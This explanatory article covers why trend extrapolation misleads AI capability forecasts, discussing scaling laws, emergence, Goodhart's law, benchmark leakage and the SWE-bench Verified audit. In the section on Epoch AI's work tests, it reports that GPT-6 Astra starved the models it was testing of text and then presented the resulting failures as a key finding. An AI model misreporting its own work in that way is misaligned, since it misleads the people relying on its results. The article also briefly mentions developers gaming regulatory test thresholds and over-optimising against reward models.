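# Why Trend Lines Mislead AI Forecasters When New Capabilities Appear

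## What a trend forecast assumes

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. In AI, the measurements are usually test scores, the length of tasks a model can finish, or the amount of computation developers use for training. A mechanistic forecast instead starts from a model of what causes the outcome. Many forecasts mix the two.

Extrapolation is popular partly because it has often worked. *AI in 2030*, a report that the research institute Epoch AI wrote for Google DeepMind in September 2025, gives the example of the computation used in the largest training runs, which has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Anyone who extended that trend in 2020 would have come reasonably close to the largest run of 2024. The report also contains a forecast simple enough to examine in detail.

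### The parts of a forecast

Epoch AI wrote that, based on 2025 trends, AI could solve FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as early as 2027. The forecasters collected published scores and kept only those of models that plausibly held the record when they came out. They rescaled the scores so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores over time and read off when it nears the top. They left compute and data quality out of the fit.

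The forecasters' target is something like the ability to do useful mathematical research. Nobody can measure that directly, so they use a proxy, in this case a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. They assume that the score and the ability rise together all the way up the scale. Epoch AI itself had doubts about this, because FrontierMath answers are numbers or simple expressions, which are easy to check but may also let a model find them by brute force. Its defence was that people overfitted to earlier benchmarks too, and that solving those benchmarks was still associated with real progress. That defence is reasonable, but it is also an extrapolation from the earlier benchmarks.

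A benchmark also has a limited range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and an extremely bad model both score 0%, so the benchmark can't distinguish them. A benchmark saturates when models solve nearly all its tasks, and it then no longer separates the strong models. Ho and colleagues write that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months.

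A trend forecast also depends on its driver, the quantity on the horizontal axis. Epoch AI's curve uses time, which doesn't itself make models better at mathematics. A forecaster who plots scores against time therefore assumes that whatever did make them better will keep growing at its old pace. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) work through one such case. The length of task that AI agents can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, but so has compute, and in their model, task length grows more slowly when compute does. Epoch AI supports its extrapolation with a mechanistic argument. Much of its report argues that money, chips, power and data will let compute keep growing until 2030.

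A trend forecast also assumes a shape for the curve, and different shapes can give quite different forecasts from the same data. Suppose the best score on an invented test was 20% in January 2025 and 50% in January 2026. On a sigmoid, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), rises by the same amount each year, here by 1.39. A straight line and a sigmoid through those two points both reach 80% in January 2027. The straight line then reaches 100% in September 2027, while the sigmoid reaches 90% in August 2027 and 95% in February 2028, and never reaches 100%.

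Real data often cannot settle which curve to use. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, to four measures of AI capability. It scored each curve on how well it predicted later data left out of the fit. On three of the measures, several accelerating curves did well, and the researchers concluded that they could not determine a precise growth rate.

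Finally, the forecast date depends on what counts as "solved". In the invented example, the same sigmoid gives dates half a year apart for thresholds of 90% and 95%. The usual error band also leaves out some of the uncertainty. The bands in *AI in 2030* account for scatter around the curve and doubt about its parameters, but not for the chance that the forecaster chose the wrong kind of curve or a bad proxy. Epoch AI warned that the true uncertainty is higher.

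### Training loss, compute and the scaling law

The most regular curve in the field plots training loss against compute. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. At each step the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The error is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, and training loss is the average error, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. At one in two, the loss would be about 0.69.

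Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes loss at the end of pretraining as a measure of how well the raw model can compress the information in text (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He adds that researchers can use this loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Universal scaling law* (2026) uses a standard approximation, which multiplies six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and the number of training tokens. By this formula, training a model with ten billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations.

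A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from compute, data or model size. The basic version for compute is

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and E, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would sometimes guess the next token wrong, and more compute cannot remove that part of the error. The rest, aC^(−b), is the error that remains because the model is imperfect, and it shrinks as compute grows.

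How fast it shrinks depends on b. A well-known study of language models by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually called Chinchilla, fitted exponents of 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data, figures that *Predict before you train* (2026) quotes for comparison with its own. If a developer splits compute between size and data in the best way, the two combine into b = (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), by a formula in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). That is about 0.15. Now take an illustrative E of 1.7, and call the compute of some first run 1, with a reducible loss of 1 at that point (so a = 1):

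| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.700 |
| 10 | 0.708 | 2.408 |
| 100 | 0.501 | 2.201 |
| 1,000 | 0.355 | 2.055 |
| 10,000 | 0.251 | 1.951 |

Every tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the reducible loss, so halving that loss takes roughly a hundredfold increase. The gains shrink with each increase, but they are predictable.

This assumes the constants are right. Suppose a forecaster has only the first three rows and measures the third loss as 2.211 instead of 2.201. The curve that passes exactly through the three points then has an E of about 1.80, so an error of 0.01 in one measurement has moved the estimated floor by 0.1. The floor is hard to estimate in practice too. *Predict before you train*, a paper on models for particle physics, fitted 136 points and still did not resolve the irreducible loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a literature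 survey which found that scaling-law estimates are hard to reproduce, and unreliable when they rest on small models.

Still, loss has fallen predictably over many orders of magnitude of compute, and few other trends in AI are as regular. But the formula doesn't cover what a model with a loss of 2.055 can do that a model with a loss of 2.201 can't.

### More is different

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt addressed that gap in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (January 2022). He borrowed the phrase "More Is Different" from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a change in quantity can bring about a change in kind. For example, a little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely, produces a nuclear reaction. Ten thousand cars might cross a highway in 15 minutes, while twenty thousand at once might take over an hour.

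Steinhardt used "emergence" for a qualitative change that results from a quantitative increase in scale, and "phase transition" for cases where the change is sharp, as it is with uranium. The division of labour is also emergence, but it develops gradually as a population grows. Nearly everyone in a small society has to farm, while most people in a large one can do something else. Steinhardt then listed four shifts in the history of machine learning.

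- **Storage.** Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, and IBM published its first such model in 1988. The IBM researchers blamed the delay on weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Once storage was cheap, learning from data became a practical way to build AI.
- **Compute and data.** Neural networks with many layers tend to lose to simpler methods when data and compute are scarce, and to beat them easily when both are plentiful. When hardware improved enough, around 2015, the ranking flipped, and much of the hand-built engineering in fields such as translation became obsolete.
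- **Few-shot learning.** OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, though nobody had trained them to do so. In the GPT-3 family, the score on a translation test rose from 5 to 25 between models of 100 million and 400 million parameters.
- **Grokking.** A network trained on small arithmetic and logic problems got every training example right after 1,000 steps and nearly every unseen example wrong. After about 100,000 steps its accuracy on unseen examples suddenly began to climb, and by a million steps it was almost perfect. The cause lies in changes inside the network.

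Steinhardt's earlier commentary, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, gives the further example of GPT-3's skill at arithmetic, which appeared over a thirtyfold increase in model size.

Steinhardt concluded from the four shifts that pure extrapolation is self-defeating. Most machine-learning researchers predict the future by extending empirical trends, a habit Steinhardt called the Engineering worldview. But the shifts date from about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, so they are arriving faster. Anyone who extends trends should extend this one too, and expect trends to break more and more often.

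The argument is clever but fragile. The trend in how often trends break rests on three intervals, of roughly twenty years, five years and one year, between dissimilar events. The first two events transformed a whole field over a decade or so, while the last is a curve from a laboratory experiment on toy problems. Steinhardt called all four "phase transitions" when counting them, although by the post's own definition the slow ones are only emergence. Steinhardt also admitted in a footnote that the list probably suffers from selection bias and recency bias, but predicted that a carefully curated list would support the same point and offered to bet on more transitions. In an appendix, Steinhardt conceded that four data points are a sketchy basis for extrapolation and relied instead on how common emergence is in other sciences, especially biology.

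The post contrasts Engineering with a Philosophy worldview, which relies more on thought experiments and abstract argument. One reader objected that all the evidence for phase transitions is empirical, so it comes from the Engineering side. The reader argued that this evidence shows at most that phase transitions are hard to predict, and that nothing in the post shows philosophers predict them better. Steinhardt replied that neither worldview is superior and that a forecaster should use both.

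The objection seems right. A history of surprises is a good reason to widen the error bars, but it isn't enough to predict which ability will appear next, or when. Steinhardt's point still holds in a weaker form, as a warning to people who trust only extrapolation. Even for them it needs a qualification, because a new ability can emerge without breaking the measured trend. Loss kept falling smoothly while few-shot learning appeared, so the people watching the loss curve forecast loss correctly, but that forecast gave them no sign that few-shot learning was coming.

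### Three ways to fail

The simplest failure is that the score keeps rising on schedule while the ability it is a proxy for does not. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a small example. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The rules allowed looking things up, and finding an obscure paper is a useful skill, but it isn't quite the skill the problem was meant to test. One such case hardly matters, but a forecast becomes unreliable if cases like it make up a growing share of the score.

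A forecast can also fail because its proxy gives no sign of an ability that is coming. In 2025 Epoch AI listed "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as a task on which AI did not yet show much improvement with scale. There was no curve to extend, and Epoch AI said only that AI might plausibly prove substantive results by itself before 2030. By August 2026 AI systems had resolved several open problems in mathematics, as Adamczewski and Bloom note in *FrontierMath Erdős*. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of that rise may reflect a change in what authors choose to disclose. Even so, an accurate forecast of benchmark scores could have left a reader unprepared for this change in mathematical research.

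In the remaining case, the proxy is fine but the causes behind the curve change. Around 2024, developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, and to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of general capability then grew almost twice as fast as in the two years before. Training loss did not reflect this change. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 at the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but with scores of 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below o1.

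AI itself may be the next cause to change, since it now does part of the work of building AI. Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an analysis by the evaluation group METR that Scripps News covered in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). It is hard for outsiders to judge how much of that speed-up comes from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings. The causes behind a trend can also weaken. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues for taking short timelines seriously and relies on extrapolation for the next few years, but warns that spending on compute and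 research can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030.

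## Goodhart's law and benchmarks that stop tracking ability

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, gave a paper on British monetary policy. The Bank's economists had found a fairly stable relation between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held, and hoped to use it to control the money supply. After the Bank loosened its controls on lending in 1971, the money supply grew much faster than their equations predicted. Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it, comes from Keith Hoskin (1996) and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997). Both versions are called Goodhart's law.

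The American economist Robert Lucas made a related objection in 1976, which economists call the Lucas critique. Governments were using equations fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that the numbers in those equations depend on how people behave, which changes when they expect a different policy. For example, high inflation had often gone together with low unemployment. But if a government raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages accordingly, and the extra jobs disappear. Lucas wanted economists to make mechanistic forecasts, working out behaviour from people's aims and constraints, which a new policy does not change. These forecasts can still fail if the economist is wrong about the aims.

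AI developers also respond to policy. Suppose a government restricts every model that scores above 70% on a hacking test, because earlier models above that score could break into real systems. Developers then have a reason to keep their models at 69%, perhaps by removing the test's topics from the training data. The relation between score and danger was observed in models built before the rule, so it may not hold for new ones.

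### Four variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from its target. Each would make a different kind of AI forecast unreliable.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is the target plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for large errors. A forecaster who takes the best model's record score at face value will overestimate its ability.

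Causal Goodhart happens when the proxy and the target rise together but the proxy doesn't cause the target. Suppose models with high bar exam scores have also been good at reviewing contracts, because broad training improves both. A developer then drills a new model on thousands of old bar exams. A forecaster who predicts from the new score that the model will be better at reviewing contracts will probably be wrong, because the drilling raised the score without the broad training that used to produce high scores.

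In adversarial Goodhart, someone who gains from a high score exploits the proxy. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) recounts a finding by Singh and colleagues that some companies privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best result. Anyone who extends the leaderboard's trend to predict how much people will like future models is therefore partly extending a trend in how many variants companies test.

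In extremal Goodhart, the relation between a measure and the goal holds in the range where people observed it but fails outside that range. Garrabrant had earlier given the example of basketball. Tall people tend to be better at it, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. A forecaster runs the same risk when predicting how useful a coding model that scores 95% on a test will be from how useful models are when they score between 20% and 60%.

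New capabilities trigger the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. A forecaster who fits a trend before an ability appears has seen how score and target relate only in models without that ability. The first model that has it is outside the observed range, even if it scores just a few points higher than the last one. Luck, drilling and selective reporting can also spoil a forecast, but they can do so even if models never learn to do anything new.

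Some tests require a model to repair well-known programs. A model that remembers little about those programs can pass only by working out the repair, so its score is a decent measure of programming skill. A later model that remembers the programs' published histories in detail can sometimes pass by recalling the human programmers' fixes. Better memory is a real ability, but it makes a pass weaker evidence of programming skill. Some new abilities, such as recognising a test, also make adversarial Goodhart possible. The extremal variant can appear within a single training run, as when a developer optimises too hard against a reward model (a network that predicts human ratings) and the predicted rating keeps rising while the real quality falls.

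### How much of a record is luck

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a model's score S is its ability A plus noise N, and that A and N are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise covers everything that moves the score without being ability, such as lucky guesses or a choice of questions that happens to suit the model. The expected ability at a given score s is then

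E[A | S = s] = s × Var(A) / (Var(A) + Var(N)) = s/2

So a model with a score of 3 has an expected ability of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is, on average, luck. The 95% range for its ability is 0.1 to 2.9. If researchers gave the same model another test with new noise, they should expect a score of about 1.5. On a more accurate test, with a quarter of the noise variance, the expected ability is 0.8 of the score instead of half, so a score of 3 implies an expected ability of 2.4.

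Forecasters often fit a line through the best model at each date, which selects in this way. Epoch AI's FrontierMath forecast, for example, kept only the record-holders. This does limited harm to a forecast if about the same number of models compete each year and the noise stays the same. Luck then inflates every record by a similar amount, so the line is too high but has roughly the right slope.

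The slope is misleading when the number of models grows. In the next table, developers release more models, but the models do not improve as a group.

| Models tested | Expected best score | Expected ability of that model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

Going from ten models to a hundred raises the record by 1.37 but the record-holder's ability by only 0.68, so a trend line through the records would show twice the real progress. Many AI scores have moved by much more than their noise over several years, so luck can't explain much of that change. Luck matters more over a few months, or when the top two models are a point apart.

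### What the tail of the error does

The halving in that example depends on the normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied other distributions and dropped the assumption that ability and error are independent. They write the proxy M as the goal G plus an error. To model optimisation, they keep only the cases where M exceeds a threshold m, then raise m. They distinguish four outcomes.

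| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | The correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

When goal and error are both normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal for large m is approximately

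E[G | M > m] ≈ m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0 this gives m/2, the same halving as before. This case is benign because expected ability keeps rising with the threshold. But the correlation between score and ability among the selected models shrinks as the threshold rises, to about 0.14 at a threshold of 10. A forecaster can trust that models with record scores are getting better, but shouldn't be very confident about which of the top two is better.

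The slope in the formula can also be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the error varies more than the ability and tends to be largest in weak models, so higher scores go with lower ability. (Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that the goal varies more than the error.) This needn't worry a forecaster much, because the negative correlation would hold across the whole range, and anyone who had checked the proxy against past data would have rejected it. Proxies that track ability in the middle of the range but fail at the top are more dangerous.

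That can happen when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose also that ability has a light tail and is independent of the error. An extremely high score then almost always comes from an extremely large error. Because that error is unrelated to ability, if the score cutoff is high enough, the expected ability of the selected models is close to the average of all models.

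Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed an example of the strong outcome. The goal follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error follows a Pareto distribution, which is heavy-tailed. They linked the two so that the largest errors tend to go with the smallest values of the goal. Among cases with a score above m, the expected goal then shrinks like (η/m)^(k−1), where η is the smallest possible error and k is larger for thinner tails. If η is 1 and k is 3, the cases with a score above 20 have an expected goal of about 0.0025, compared with 1 across all cases. A thinner tail makes the expected goal shrink faster, because a huge error is then so unlikely that it only occurs when the goal is very close to zero.

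The example is artificial, though it roughly resembles a weak model whose developer trained it on the answers. A benchmark score also can't exceed 100%, so it has no infinite tail. But past scores come mostly from the middle of the distribution, and distributions that look alike in the middle can have very different tails. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a good fit to past data which of the four outcomes is coming.

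*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where a proxy breaks, that the strong outcome is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on how far they optimise. The mathematics supports the first claim well. It gives less support to the second, because the strong outcome in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example depends on a specially chosen link between error and goal. Without that link, the goal falls back to its average, not its minimum.

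### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of AI programming. Each problem comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the repair, and has to write a change without seeing the tests used to grade it. It passes if the tests that failed before now succeed and the other tests still do. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and 500 were kept.

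By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting its scores on SWE-bench Verified, and it explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The record score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the test. It took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

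In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

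The 59.4% figure covers only these hard problems, so it means 82 of them, or about 16% of the whole test. A flawless programmer who failed those 82 and passed the rest would score about 84%. A model might score higher, since OpenAI described the flawed problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model might guess the right function name. The other 362 problems may contain flaws too. But the record was already within a few points of 84%, so many of the remaining points were for guessing or remembering unstated requirements. This is extremal Goodhart in a real benchmark. Although a rise from 40% to 60% was good evidence of better programming, a rise from 80% to 90% would have been much weaker evidence.

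GPT-5.2 also showed signs of relying on memory. It solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it. The 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the record score had gained in six months, though nobody knows how many of them the model solved because of memory.

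To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem on the test, over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so from only the problem's ID. The experiment shows that all three models had seen some of the problems in training. It doesn't measure how much this raised their scores, although OpenAI also found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen.

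Flawed tests push the score below the model's real ability, while leaked answers push it above. A forecaster who saw the curve flatten in early 2026 and predicted a slowdown in AI programming would have extrapolated from a fault in the benchmark. Correcting only for the flawed tests wouldn't have made the forecast reliable, because some of the remaining rise came from leaks, and the size of each effect is unknown.

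OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a reference page on the older test, is labeled "Flawed". It also reports that in February 2026 Epoch AI substantially upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model works on the problems. Such an upgrade can cause a jump in a trend line even if the models stay the same.

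Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, use this audit to dismiss benchmark gains as evidence of growing ability. They add that leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They admit that the newer test's longer and harder tasks explain some of the gap. Their case against the benchmark is strong, but a flawed benchmark doesn't show whether ability has grown. Judging that requires other evidence, and some of it can't be explained by leaked answers. For example, AI systems have resolved open problems in mathematics, which had no known solutions to leak.

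### Epoch AI's own work

A forecaster who doubts a proxy can try to measure something closer to the target. Epoch AI did this by giving AI models the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks. The tasks came from graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

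In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting on average 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over, but at 65% a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. If the models met the easier criteria first, they are also less than 65% of the way to automation.

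A test with a fixed answer key could easily miss some of the models' mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced an overcrowded chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. The models were better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis.

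In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced that Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's index of general capability, scoring above what the earlier trend predicted. Later that month, Epoch AI tested six newer models on real tasks from its work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard for employees, including Fable 5.2 and the other model that led the index.

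These results are compatible. The index compares models with one another, while the work test compares them with a fixed human standard, so a model can improve quickly and still fall below that standard. The work test is limited because its eleven tasks, all from one research institute, are a small sample of the world's office work, and because a real new employee can ask questions and submit a second draft.

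It would also be hard to build a trend line from this test. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the average score can stay at 65% while AI takes over more of the work. A steady rise in the score could also mislead. Going from 65% to 85% might change little in the office, because staff would still have to find and fix the mistakes, but the last few points would let them stop checking. The number of tasks above the threshold is probably more useful than the average for forecasting AI's economic effects.

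### When scores do carry over

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, remained a mostly reliable measure of progress in image recognition after years of competition, although Goodhart's law might lead one to expect otherwise. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this by building a new test set, following the original recipe as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the old scores had overstated how well the models did on new photographs. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test went with slightly more than a point on the new one.

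Miller, Taori and colleagues found the same pattern much more widely in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They compared models' accuracy on the kind of data they had trained on with their accuracy on a shifted dataset, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, once the researchers had rescaled both accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function, Φ⁻¹:

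Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

With made-up values of β = 1 and α = −0.5, a model that scores 50% on the original data scores 31% on the shifted data, one that scores 84% drops to 69%, and one that scores 98% drops to 94%. A forecaster who knows the line can use the old benchmark to predict performance in the new setting without assuming that the two scores are equal.

The line has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions of images and for a set of tissue images from different hospitals. A new training method can also move models off the line. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from captioned images on the web, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. CLIP and an older network both scored 76% on ImageNet, but on sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60% and the older network 25%. A forecaster who relied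 on the old line would have badly underestimated CLIP's score on the sketches. The line therefore describes models that developers build in similar ways, and it can fail when the causes of progress change.

ImageNet kept tracking ability much better than SWE-bench Verified did, most likely because the image models hadn't trained on the test answers. Researchers chose designs that did well on the test, which is a mild form of selection, but the models still had to recognise the photographs. The solutions to SWE-bench Verified were on the public web, and the models tested on it had learned from them.

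A fresh test is a good way to tell these situations apart, and Epoch AI recently did something similar with a video game. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The game is nearly a decade old, and the models' training data included a lot about it, so the researchers also tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier (top human players win an estimated 95% of runs, compared with 85% in the original), so the two rates don't show how much the training data helped. But a model that had only memorised advice about the old game would probably not have won a third of its runs in the new one.

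Steinhardt, whose "More Is Different" argument warned against relying on trends, argued soon afterwards in *Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far* (2022) that findings often survive the arrival of new abilities. One example is that neural networks have remained vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers discovered these in 2013, and the problem has persisted through several changes in how people build and train networks. Another example is that models pretrained on more data need fewer labelled examples to learn a new task. Steinhardt added that one still has to think about which finding will generalise and what could stop it.

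The finding about labelled examples points towards few-shot learning. If more pretraining keeps reducing the number of examples a model needs, it should eventually need only a handful. Researchers had evidence of this trend from about 2016, several years before GPT-3. Extending it would have given forecasters some warning, which the loss curve did not. That is easier to notice now than it was then, when forecasters had many other trends to choose from.

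## Why a task score can jump while training loss falls smoothly

### Abilities that only larger models had

Few-shot learning was one of many abilities that appeared while the loss curve stayed smooth. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of others. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, which is narrower than Steinhardt's definition. As training compute increases, the score for such an ability typically stays at the level of random guessing, sometimes over several orders of magnitude, and then rises well above it. Someone who extended the flat part of the curve would have predicted that the score would stay at that level.

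These are some of their examples, with the scale at which each ability appeared:

| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
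| Gaining from written-out reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On Word in Context, the task in the last row, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size when given a single example. Its developers suspected this was because the model processes text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that processes it in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design, used about eight times as much compute, and beat chance. Extending GPT-3's flat trend line would have led to the wrong forecast, and so would relying on its developers' explanation.

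Wei and colleagues warned that better data or training could lower the thresholds in the table, and this soon happened. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. So a forecaster can't safely assume that later models will need as much compute to gain an ability as the first model that had it.

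### Ten steps in a row

Wei and colleagues already suspected that the scoring method explained part of the pattern. They looked again at six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. The loss on the correct answers was falling even in small models whose scores were still near chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) gave a general explanation for such jumps in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors on different steps are independent. The model passes only if it gets all ten right, which has probability p¹⁰. The loss on one step is −ln p, as in training.

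| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Average number of wrong steps | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

From the first row to the fourth, the model's error rate per step halves three times, while its success rate rises from under 1% to 60%. A researcher who plots only the last column sees an ability appear, even though the number of wrong steps falls gradually.

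A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.5 passes about one task in a thousand. On a test of 100 tasks, it has about a 91% chance of passing none, which would make it look as if it can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong symbols in each answer rather than requiring a perfect match, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. But they could query only four model sizes, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. Their results show that small models had some skill, but don't rule out a sharp change between those two sizes.

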